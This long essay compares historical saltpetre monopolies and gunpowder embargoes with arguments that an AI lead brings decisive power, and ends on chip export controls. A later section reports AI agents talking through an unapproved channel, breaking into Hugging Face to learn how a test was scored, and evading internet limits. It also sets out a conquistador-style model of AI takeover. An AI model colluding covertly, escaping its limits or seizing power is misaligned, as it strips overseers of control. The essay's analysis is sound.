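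Anger about the churches was part of the background to the Petition of Right of 1628, in which Parliament tried to limit royal power. In 1641 the Grand Remonstrance, Parliament's list of grievances against Charles I, complained of the saltpetre men's "vexation and oppression". Taxes and religion did far more to bring about the Civil War that followed, but the digging also hurt Charles politically. It never supplied enough saltpetre, and in the 1630s he struggled to reach a target of 288 tons a year. Parliament resumed the digging once it needed powder for its own army.

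Indian saltpetre ended the conflict between the diggers and their neighbours. In several years of Charles II's reign (1660 to 1685), England imported more than 1,000 tons of it.

### The Bengal supply

Most of this saltpetre came from Bihar, on the Ganges in north-eastern India, where monsoon rain washed nitrates out of the soil and the dry season left them on the surface as a crust. *The Indian saltpeter trade, the military revolution and the rise of Britain* (Frey, 2009) describes how the *nuniyas*, a poor group whom higher castes considered unclean, collected it. They rented plots where cattle spent part of the day, ploughed the cattle's urine into the ground from July to September, scraped up the residue after the rains and boiled it over wood fires. A family working for six to nine months made about 630 to 1,160 kilograms of raw saltpetre, and refining removed roughly half of that.

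The Dutch East India Company began shipping Indian saltpetre to Europe in 1618, and the English company followed within a few years. Saltpetre was cheap to carry because it served as ballast, which the ships needed anyway. But for well over a century, Indian rulers and merchants decided how much the Europeans could buy. In 1629 the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan, who had the right to buy first, ordered 234 tons for a military campaign and left the companies to compete for what remained at Agra. In Bihar, only a few licensed merchants could sell saltpetre, and from the 1680s they usually refused to bid against one another. A rumour that the Mughals might stop sales to Christian powers, as the Ottomans had asked, roughly doubled the price.

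After the English East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Mir Jafar, the new ruler of Bengal and Bihar, gave it a permanent monopoly of saltpetre. Two years later the Company defeated a Dutch force sent to protect Dutch trade, and until 1763 British ships carried almost all the Indian saltpetre that reached Europe. The Company then let the French and Dutch buy fixed amounts in peacetime and could withhold them in wartime.

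Frey argues that this helped make Britain a global power, and he estimates that taking Bengal gave it control of 70 per cent of the world's saltpetre production. His own figures support a smaller share. In the 1770s India produced about 6,750 tons a year and the rest of the world about 2,800, so 70 per cent was the share of all India, including regions the British did not rule. Europeans exported 4,500 tons from India, and 90 per cent of that went through Calcutta, the Company's main port in Bengal. Those exports, about 4,050 tons, were 42 per cent of world production. Some of the saltpetre that stayed in India also came from Company territory, so the British share was probably between 42 and 70 per cent. The total for the rest of the world is also partly guesswork, since Frey had no production figures for China or South-East Asia.

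Britain had a very large share of the saltpetre on sale, which mattered more to European governments than its share of world production. Frey thinks Britain wanted revenue and buyers who depended on India, and he doubts that it mainly wanted to keep saltpetre from its rivals. Indian saltpetre cost a third as much as European saltpetre even after shipping, and by the 1790s almost all the German states had given up trying to make their own.

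The Company was harsher inside India. It treated unlicensed nuniyas as smugglers and pressed Indian rulers to close their saltpetre works and accept a yearly ration. In 1799 British troops captured a fort belonging to Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, and found 100,000 musket balls, powder for only a quarter of them, and no saltpetre. This is one of the clearest signs in these cases that controlling a supply left an enemy short.

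### France makes its own

France lost its supply of Indian saltpetre in the middle of the Seven Years' War (1756 to 1763). It went back to scraping saltpetre from damp walls and floors, and collected 761 tons. It made about 725 tons of gunpowder, roughly half of what it thought it needed.

The loss of Bengal was only one cause of France's powder shortage. According to Bret (1994), in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres*, a study of the French powder administration, the Crown had leased its gunpowder monopoly to private financiers since 1665. They made huge profits from hunting powder and exports while the army and navy went short. Bret counts the shortage among the causes of France's defeat. France's naval losses in 1759 surely mattered at least as much, because they left it hardly able to reinforce its colonies, however much powder it had at home.

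On 1 July 1775, the finance minister Turgot replaced the financiers with a state body, the Régie des Poudres. One of its four directors was Antoine Lavoisier, France's leading chemist. Shortly before taking over, the directors sent local officials 33 questions about their saltpetre production. They also collected chemists' writings on the subject and had the Academy of Sciences offer a prize for better methods. The entries were so poor that the Academy postponed the award from 1778 to 1782.

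Lavoisier and his colleagues had placed their greatest hopes in nitre beds. Nobles, chemists and even villages built them, but with only limited success, and Mauskopf (1995), in *Lavoisier and the improvement of gunpowder production*, calls the effort an unsuccessful "crash program". The directors also tried to replace saltpetre with potassium chlorate, a newly discovered explosive salt. In 1788 a trial batch exploded at the Essonnes powder works and killed one of the directors.

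The simpler measure of teaching saltpetre makers to use potash, a salt extracted from wood ash, did work. Much of the nitrate in French earth was calcium nitrate, which absorbs moisture and makes poor gunpowder. Potash turns calcium nitrate into potassium nitrate, so makers who used it properly got more saltpetre from the same earth. An official who taught this in Touraine, Anjou and Poitou doubled output there in four years. The Régie could spread the method because it already bought from some 800 workshops and trained its officials in chemistry. Mauskopf considers this training Lavoisier's main contribution to better gunpowder.

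French saltpetre production rose from 832 tons in 1775 to 1,273 in 1784 and 1,812 in 1788. Output therefore took about nine years after the reform to grow by half and thirteen to double, by which time three decades had passed since the loss of Bengal. Even then, France imported several shiploads of Indian saltpetre a year, especially for its best artillery powder.

### The embargo on the American colonies

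Britain's North American colonies depended on imported gunpowder even more than France depended on imported saltpetre. The colonists had once run small powder mills, but British powder was cheaper, so they let the mills decay. By 1775 only one was working, according to *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013), though other accounts give three.

On 19 October 1774, six months before fighting began in the American colonies, the British government banned the export of gunpowder, arms and ammunition for six months. The order, printed in The London Gazette, covered every destination and did not name the colonies. But Naval Documents of the American Revolution records that Lord Dartmouth, the minister responsible for America, sent it to the colonial governors and told them to seize any powder or arms that people tried to import. The government renewed the ban in April 1775.

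The embargo nearly worked in the first year. The Continental Army had about 80,000 pounds of powder in the spring of 1775 and had used almost all of it by December, according to Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution*. In August George Washington learned that his troops outside Boston had only half a pound of powder per man. One of his generals wrote that Washington did not speak for half an hour. The British didn't attack, and other colonies soon sent more powder.

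Making saltpetre proved harder than the rebels had hoped. Magazines and pamphlets printed instructions, but Boston 1775's *How Not to Make Saltpetre* (2013) notes that no two of nine published methods agreed. They differed even on whether to start with earth that had absorbed urine. The colonists had little of the tacit knowledge needed to judge which instructions to trust. They built new powder mills anyway, but these began to run out of saltpetre in 1777.

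The Americans got round the embargo mainly by finding new suppliers. In August 1775 a raiding party took about 100 barrels of powder from a British magazine in Bermuda, with islanders' help. That month, ten months after the ban began, the British navy stationed two ships to intercept the many American vessels secretly loading arms in French Hispaniola. Other American vessels traded at the Dutch island of St Eustatius. In September Congress set up a committee to import up to 500 tons of gunpowder, or the ingredients to make it.

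In 1776 Congress sent Silas Deane, a merchant, to Paris. There he met the playwright Beaumarchais, who set up a sham trading company to smuggle supplies, including powder from Lavoisier's works, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Deane arranged for almost a million pounds of powder, about 450 tons. Making that much would have taken nearly two-fifths of French saltpetre production for 1776, when the reform had barely begun to raise output. Some of the powder may well have contained Indian saltpetre that Britain had allowed France to buy.

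About 90 per cent of American powder came from overseas, mostly through the French West Indies, according to Revolutionary War Journal. Dick warns that sources disagree on the share, but finds they agree that without imported or captured powder, the army would have run out several times in 1776. He adds that practically all the powder the Americans used in the Saratoga campaign of 1777, their first great victory, was French. Powder stayed scarce throughout the war, and in 1780 the shortage helped rule out a siege of New York. The embargo made the war harder for the Americans but couldn't stop it while a rival power wanted them to win.

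### Saltpetre and British power

Britain lost the American war even though it controlled Bengal from the start and used more than 1,600 tons of gunpowder a year, compared with 647 tons a year in the Seven Years' War, which it won. Plentiful powder could not make up for having too few soldiers to hold a continent, or for having to fight the French, Spanish and Dutch navies as well by 1781.

The wars with France from 1793 to 1815 give Frey better evidence. Britain took over Dutch trading posts in India in 1795 and closed the Danish market in 1801, which left France without Indian saltpetre. Frey says French production collapsed after three years of war, and that Napoleon repeatedly begged for ammunition during his Italian campaign. Cressy views Lavoisier's reform more favourably and thinks it later met Revolutionary France's needs. Even if Frey is right about the shortage, France still defeated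 Austria, Prussia and Russia and dominated the continent for years.

Britain gained more from having plenty of saltpetre than from France's shortage of it. It could train soldiers with live ammunition and arm anyone willing to fight Napoleon. Between 1808 and 1811 it sent Spanish guerrillas 336,000 muskets and 60 million cartridges. France had more than twice Great Britain's population, so the British needed allies to do much of the fighting on land.

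That generosity depended on the heavy English taxes that Hoffman describes. A law of 1791 also made the East India Company sell saltpetre to the state for less than a third of what it cost to ship, and the Company lost £436,000 on these sales between 1793 and 1809. Its shareholders therefore bore much of the cost of the state's gunpowder, while the nuniyas stayed poor.

The monopoly also depended on the navy, since saltpetre in Bihar was no use to Britain unless British ships could carry it to London and keep French ships away. *Empire and gunpowder*, a study of the Company's armies, attributes the Company's advantage in India to efficient administration and standardised manufacturing, which its Indian rivals lacked.

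Frey himself warns against technological determinism and ranks finance and management above saltpetre. That ranking seems right, because before 1757 Britain had already fought several major wars with saltpetre it bought in India without controlling the source, and it could probably have kept doing so at a higher price. Control of Bengal made British firepower cheaper and more reliable, but Britain relied on taxes, ships and allies to turn that firepower into power.

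In the nineteenth century, buyers found other sources, especially the nitrate deposits of Peru. The American powder company Du Pont developed a blasting powder that used sodium nitrate instead of Indian saltpetre.

German chemists ended the dependence on natural sources of nitrate in the 1910s, when they began to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air on an industrial scale and convert it into nitrates. During the First World War the British navy cut Germany off from Chile's nitrate deposits, but German factories made enough nitrates to keep the army supplied.

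## The claim that whoever leads in AI gains a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that whoever first had a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, might gain a decisive strategic advantage. He meant a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Nobody who held bronze, iron or gunpowder came close to that. Controlling Bengal's saltpetre, for example, made Britain's wars cheaper but did not let Britain rule Europe.

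Much of Bostrom's argument depends on how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish the transition before the second has begun it, but if it takes decades, rivals will have time to copy, buy or steal the technology, and several projects will probably advance together.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) was possible even if AI took years to transform the world, and he restated the argument in Kokotajlo (2021), *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He assumed that the transformation would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of all others in the industrial era could have conquered the world, as the Germany of 1939 might have done in 1910. At the faster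 pace, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

Readers objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, when the rest of the world could not have supplied a mechanised army. They also pointed out that the United States had a lead of about 30 years over its opponents in Afghanistan and still failed politically.

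Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a much larger audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thought a lead of a few months could be enough, because in that time AI might go from human level to far beyond it. The leader could then have superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that built thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

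*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and divides it into three steps. According to the doctrine, AI that automates AI research first gives the leader a lead that nobody can close. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop superior weapons. Third, these weapons can disable every rival's defences at little cost.

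Some people who accept those steps do not want a race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reasoned that no state could tolerate a rival's monopoly on superintelligence, so states would sabotage any project that came near it. They proposed deterrence based on that threat.

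The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). This is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, since a country can set global standards without being able to conquer others. The plan also compares AI to the space race, which the United States won without disarming the Soviet Union. But officials have described the stakes in stronger terms. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

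AI companies have an interest in the argument too, because politicians use it to oppose regulating them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the largest firms promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. Their motives help explain why the argument spread so quickly, though they don't make it false.

### Conquistadors, Hittites and stirrups

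Writers on AI often support the claim with history, and some of that history is out of date. In *From Iron to AI*, Chen lists iron among the ancient sources of state power and writes that the Hittites mastered it around 1200 BCE, gaining "a significant military advantage". But the Hittite Empire was about to fall around then, and its royal guard had been carrying bronze-headed lances.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, repeats the idea that the stirrup reshaped medieval society, which most specialists reject. Its other examples are better. Marine chronometers let navies find their longitude, and steamships and quinine let European armies travel up tropical rivers and survive there. The paper concludes that general-purpose technologies and long-term economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons. That agrees with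 the history of gunpowder, in which success depended heavily on taxes, ships and allies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other allies who fought beside Cortés.

Kokotajlo has made the most careful argument from the conquests. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk that recaps his earlier writing, he argues that someone can take over a region without first becoming stronger than everyone else there combined. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque were never that strong, yet each gained control of rich territory or trade within a few years.

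Kokotajlo doesn't attribute this mainly to weapons. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had more experience of this kind of venture, and knew whom to ally with, when they could break a promise and when to seize a ruler. By analogy, an AI would not need miraculous weapons to take over. It might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion, and it could work through people who took its advice.

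The main objection was that the conquistadors won because of disease. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. He added that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 per cent, a few hundred men would still have beaten a vastly larger society. He later read several histories of the conquests and kept his view.

His examples refute the simple model, but they are weaker evidence of how often a small force succeeds. Albuquerque failed at Aden, the Spaniards lost southern Chile to the Mapuche, and the English East India Company lost its war with the Mughals. Most of the successes also required a local quarrel or a ruler the invaders could capture. So a small lead can be enough against a divided or surprised opponent, but otherwise it often fails.

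### A technology that helps to build its successor

People had to think of every improvement to bronze, iron and gunpowder, though these technologies could help indirectly, as when guns won territory whose taxes paid for more guns. AI systems can now write software, run experiments and suggest new designs, which is much of the work of building the next AI system. If they take over most of that work, the number and ability of human researchers will no longer limit progress, and each improvement will help produce the next. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement.

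A simple formula shows why the speed matters. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every $T$ months, and that the follower reaches each level $L$ months after the leader. At time $t$ the leader's ability is $A_0\,2^{t/T}$ and the follower's is $A_0\,2^{(t-L)/T}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the leader is ahead:

$$\frac{A_0\,2^{t/T}}{A_0\,2^{(t-L)/T}}=2^{L/T}$$

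| Lag $L$ | Doubling time $T$ | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 times |

If the lag stays at four months while the doubling time falls from four months to one, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. If the lag also falls to one month, the advantage stays at a factor of 2. The argument for a decisive advantage therefore needs a reason why the follower's lag would not shrink as progress sped up.

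Kokotajlo found this problem in his own argument and called it his "big mistake" in his review. He compared two rival projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of the projects if each relies only on its own ideas. But if the leader makes 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks quickly.

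He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the important research by itself would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, though that figure was a guess.

The leader gains most if only the leader speeds up. Suppose it starts with a twofold advantage and uses its best AI privately, so that its doubling time falls to one month while the follower's stays at four. After four months, the leader has improved 16-fold and the follower twofold, so the leader's advantage is 16-fold. After eight months, it is 128-fold. A company could try to do this by keeping its best models for its own research and selling only weaker ones. It would lose sales, and investors or a government would have to cover the cost.

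The formula doesn't show how much a factor of 16 would matter in a war. If it means that a system can complete 16-day programming projects instead of one-day projects, it may help a great deal with hacking but very little with supplying an infantry unit that is short of shells.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025 Amadori and colleagues cited METR's estimate that this length doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated about four months using a stricter version of the measure. Progress on these tasks has clearly sped up, but AI companies also spent far more on chips and staff in these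 years, so it is hard to isolate how much AI itself contributed to the faster progress.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most direct figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings that Anthropic's own models made and that outsiders can't easily check.

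The share of work that AI leads is also not a measure of how much faster whole projects get done. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast. To make research four times as fast, which might bring a four-month doubling time down to one month, AI would have to do 75 per cent of the work instantly. The gain could be larger if researchers used the time they saved to speed up the remaining work, or smaller if they spent it checking what the AI had done.

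OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. In a test outside OpenAI, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that the agents were still limited by their judgement of what counts as a good result.

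If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, the best models should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of ability. The top score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These rates are nearly the same, so the index showed no runaway growth by September 2026. AI's help may still be small, or it may be making up for research problems that are getting harder.

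### Diffusion and adoption

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line and that pulling ahead helps one's rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems by reasoning for longer before it answered. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that also reasoned for longer before answering. A rival can also train a model on the leader's outputs.

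Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have remained hard to copy because making them takes huge factories and a lot of tacit knowledge. But they think AI research spreads far more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. Anthropic once predicted to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. That has not happened so far, and Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading companies change places almost monthly.

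The best reply to these objections is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, since it might let a leader pull away before its knowledge spread. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns instead. Each further gain in models has required a larger increase in computing power, and AI cannot quickly build chip factories or power stations. They think rivals would catch up once the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves.

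Even a temporary lead could be decisive if its holder used it at once to disable everyone else. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that this would be a way to win, but they argue that people who want it should admit they are proposing a war of domination. They also doubt it would work, because many Chinese, Russian and American nuclear weapons are not connected to networks an AI could attack, and a country that feared losing its weapons might strike first.

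Pruet and colleagues are less sure that nuclear deterrence would survive. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, giving navies a century's worth of improvements by 2040. Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because they are hard to find. In this scenario, the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines could be obsolete before its first deployment. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a lead in AI could threaten nuclear forces that hackers cannot reach.

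The atomic bomb is the nearest precedent for a weapon that one country held alone. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, since it could not keep one on the bomb. Roggeveen replies that being first mattered in 1945, and that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the Americans. He is less sure that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. The value of a short lead may therefore depend on whether the country holding it is already fighting for survival.

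In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States and China are competing in several fields at once, and that a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. He says American companies have the best models and about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with around 10 per cent for Chinese companies. But he thinks China could lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and in putting AI into factories and machines. In his view, the most likely result is two AI powers with different strengths. An earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, identifies five separate races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

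Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, thinks the army that adopts AI best will gain more than the country that invents it. Scharre (2026) points to the years between the world wars, when every major power had access to tanks, submarines and aircraft. Britain was the first to develop aircraft carriers, but it put the air force in charge of naval aviation and fell behind Japan and the United States. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues much the same about AI, comparing armed forces that can't absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

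Scharre also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992. The opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart, so something else must usually have decided who won. The finding is hard to apply to AI because military technology changed slowly in those decades. If AI ability doubled every four months, a three-year lead would amount to nine doublings, or a factor of 512.

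Scharre wants the United States to have a lead, though he thinks it can't keep one for good. He suggests that restrictions on chips and on copying models could extend a three-month lead to 18 months. At a four-month doubling time, that would raise the leader's advantage from a factor of about 1.7 to about 23. He would use the time to repair weaknesses in software and teach the armed forces to use AI, because he expects rivals to get the same tools eventually.

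A report by RAND, an American research institute, describes a different way to gain a lasting lead. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which AI, its use across the economy and reinvested profits reinforce one another until rivals can't catch up. The post *Decisive Economic Advantage* explains that this could happen even if the technology spread fairly freely, because the leader would spend its earnings from AI on more computing power and so earn still more. This answers the objection that knowledge spreads, since a rival who copied the model would still lack the machines to run it on the same scale. But the advantage depends on the leader's firms using AI profitably, which Kahl and Scharre expect to be the difficult part.

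### Does the owner control the system?

Every version of the dominance argument assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can make it do what they want. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates people who expect one country to dominate from people who expect AI to escape control and leave humanity extinct or powerless. The two groups largely agree about how capable AI will become. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that superintelligence could give its designer enormous power or "escape human control entirely".

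Unlike a bronze sword, an AI agent can act by itself, pursuing a goal through many steps without a person choosing each one. The closest historical parallel is with armed people. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite soldiers, the Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and took over the country. Cortés sailed from Cuba against the governor's orders, then defeated the force sent to arrest him and recruited its men. Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors as a model for AI that takes power for itself, so they are an awkward example for anyone who assumes that the AI's owner will benefit.

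In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a channel nobody had approved, and roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Unlike a Byzantine admiral, who knew where his Greek fire siphons were, OpenAI established that its own agents had probably done it only four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July.

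OpenAI had trouble with later systems too. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused much of its other work on its most capable models. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

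As far as anyone has reported, none of these systems tried to seize power, and their owners could still stop them, so the incidents are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. They are much better evidence that owners don't always know what their systems are doing, and knowing would be harder if the systems were cleverer than their supervisors.

They also show that imperfect control shrinks a lead. A company that can't trust its newest model has to delay it, and each delay sets it back further when progress is faster. With a four-month doubling time, a pause that stopped all progress for half a month would leave the company about 8 per cent below where it would otherwise have been. With a one-month doubling time, it would be about 29 per cent below. So companies are more tempted to skip the pause just as the systems become harder to check. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth,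 has already argued for accepting that risk. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI's actions match what people want from it.

Kokotajlo now argues for slowing AI development. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with colleagues to delay superintelligence by having the United States and China make their AI research far more open to each other.

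### States, companies and a few people

In the United States, companies own the leading AI systems, although people who speak of an American or Chinese lead treat the country as the owner. The Byzantine emperor's workshops made Greek fire, and the Han court ran its own ironworks. The US government, by contrast, buys access to AI from firms that also sell it to others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024.

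The best American AI company may be months ahead of the best Chinese one but only weeks ahead of another American company. The United States would then have a larger lead than any single company has over its closest rival. To use that lead as a single actor, the government would have to direct the companies by law or contract, or take them over.

It is more doubtful that a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated this with Kokotajlo, found it plausible that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. A company would normally have to sell its technology to pay for the next version, and a government could tax, regulate or seize the company. In his review, Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns run with the help of AI,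 and so would not need to fight it. The East India Company's rule in Bengal is a partial precedent, but the Company depended on the Royal Navy and on Indian soldiers.

Dependence on other people has limited every ruler so far. Kings needed soldiers, smiths and tax collectors, who could desert as Orban did, demand better terms or rebel. AI that could do their work would remove much of this limit, and a few people inside a company might then hold power without the consent of its staff. As Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems, so that about ten artificial minds would make almost every important decision. When asked in effect who would choose those minds' values, he said that nobody currently could, because nobody yet knows how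 to reliably give an AI the values they choose.

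## AI chips as a material that can be controlled

Training or running a powerful AI system requires specialised chips, the part of AI most like tin. Few places can supply them, most buyers are far away, and a government that controls one step in the supply chain can stop a shipment. People who write about AI policy call the processing power of these chips "compute".

### From lithography to electricity

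The narrowest point in the supply chain is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. The machines produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, also an ingredient of bronze, at a rate of about 50,000 a second. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, would not license the sale.

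By a common estimate, the Taiwanese company TSMC uses the machines to make about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. Its customers include Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

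Many companies own data centres, but the biggest owners are American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in leading AI chips, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes smuggled and rented chips, estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about an eighth of the world's total.

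Nobody has comparable control over electricity. Any large country can build power stations, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so China may have the advantage at this last step.

### Why compute can be counted

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than the algorithms, data and skilled people that AI developers also need. Most later writers start from this argument. The United States was already restricting chip exports when the paper came out. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and skill is hard to measure. A chip is a physical object that only one party can own, and officials can identify it, count it and track it. Its speed and memory are on the data sheet. The supply chain also has several bottlenecks, so a few governments can decide who gets chips. The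 paper compares compute with uranium, which inspectors track for similar reasons.

A rough calculation shows why a large training run is hard to hide. California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of H100s needed to finish in that time is

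$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4\times10^{15}\times8.64\times10^{6}}\approx 29{,}000$$

With cooling, these chips would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. Somebody has to sell the chips, put up the building and connect the power.

The argument is weaker for running a model than for training one. Sastry and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model, many people can run it on their own machines.

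### American export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. It revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment to the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The controls also cover chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because those factories use American technology.

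President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a successor to the H100. The following month, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began judging them case by case, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

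The American government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. In July 2026 a senior US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China licensed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

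Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter mainland China. The $2.4 billion cannot include all 600,000, because that would be $4,000 a chip and an H200 costs several times as much. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

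Chinese companies also get chips by smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes unnoticed, it estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

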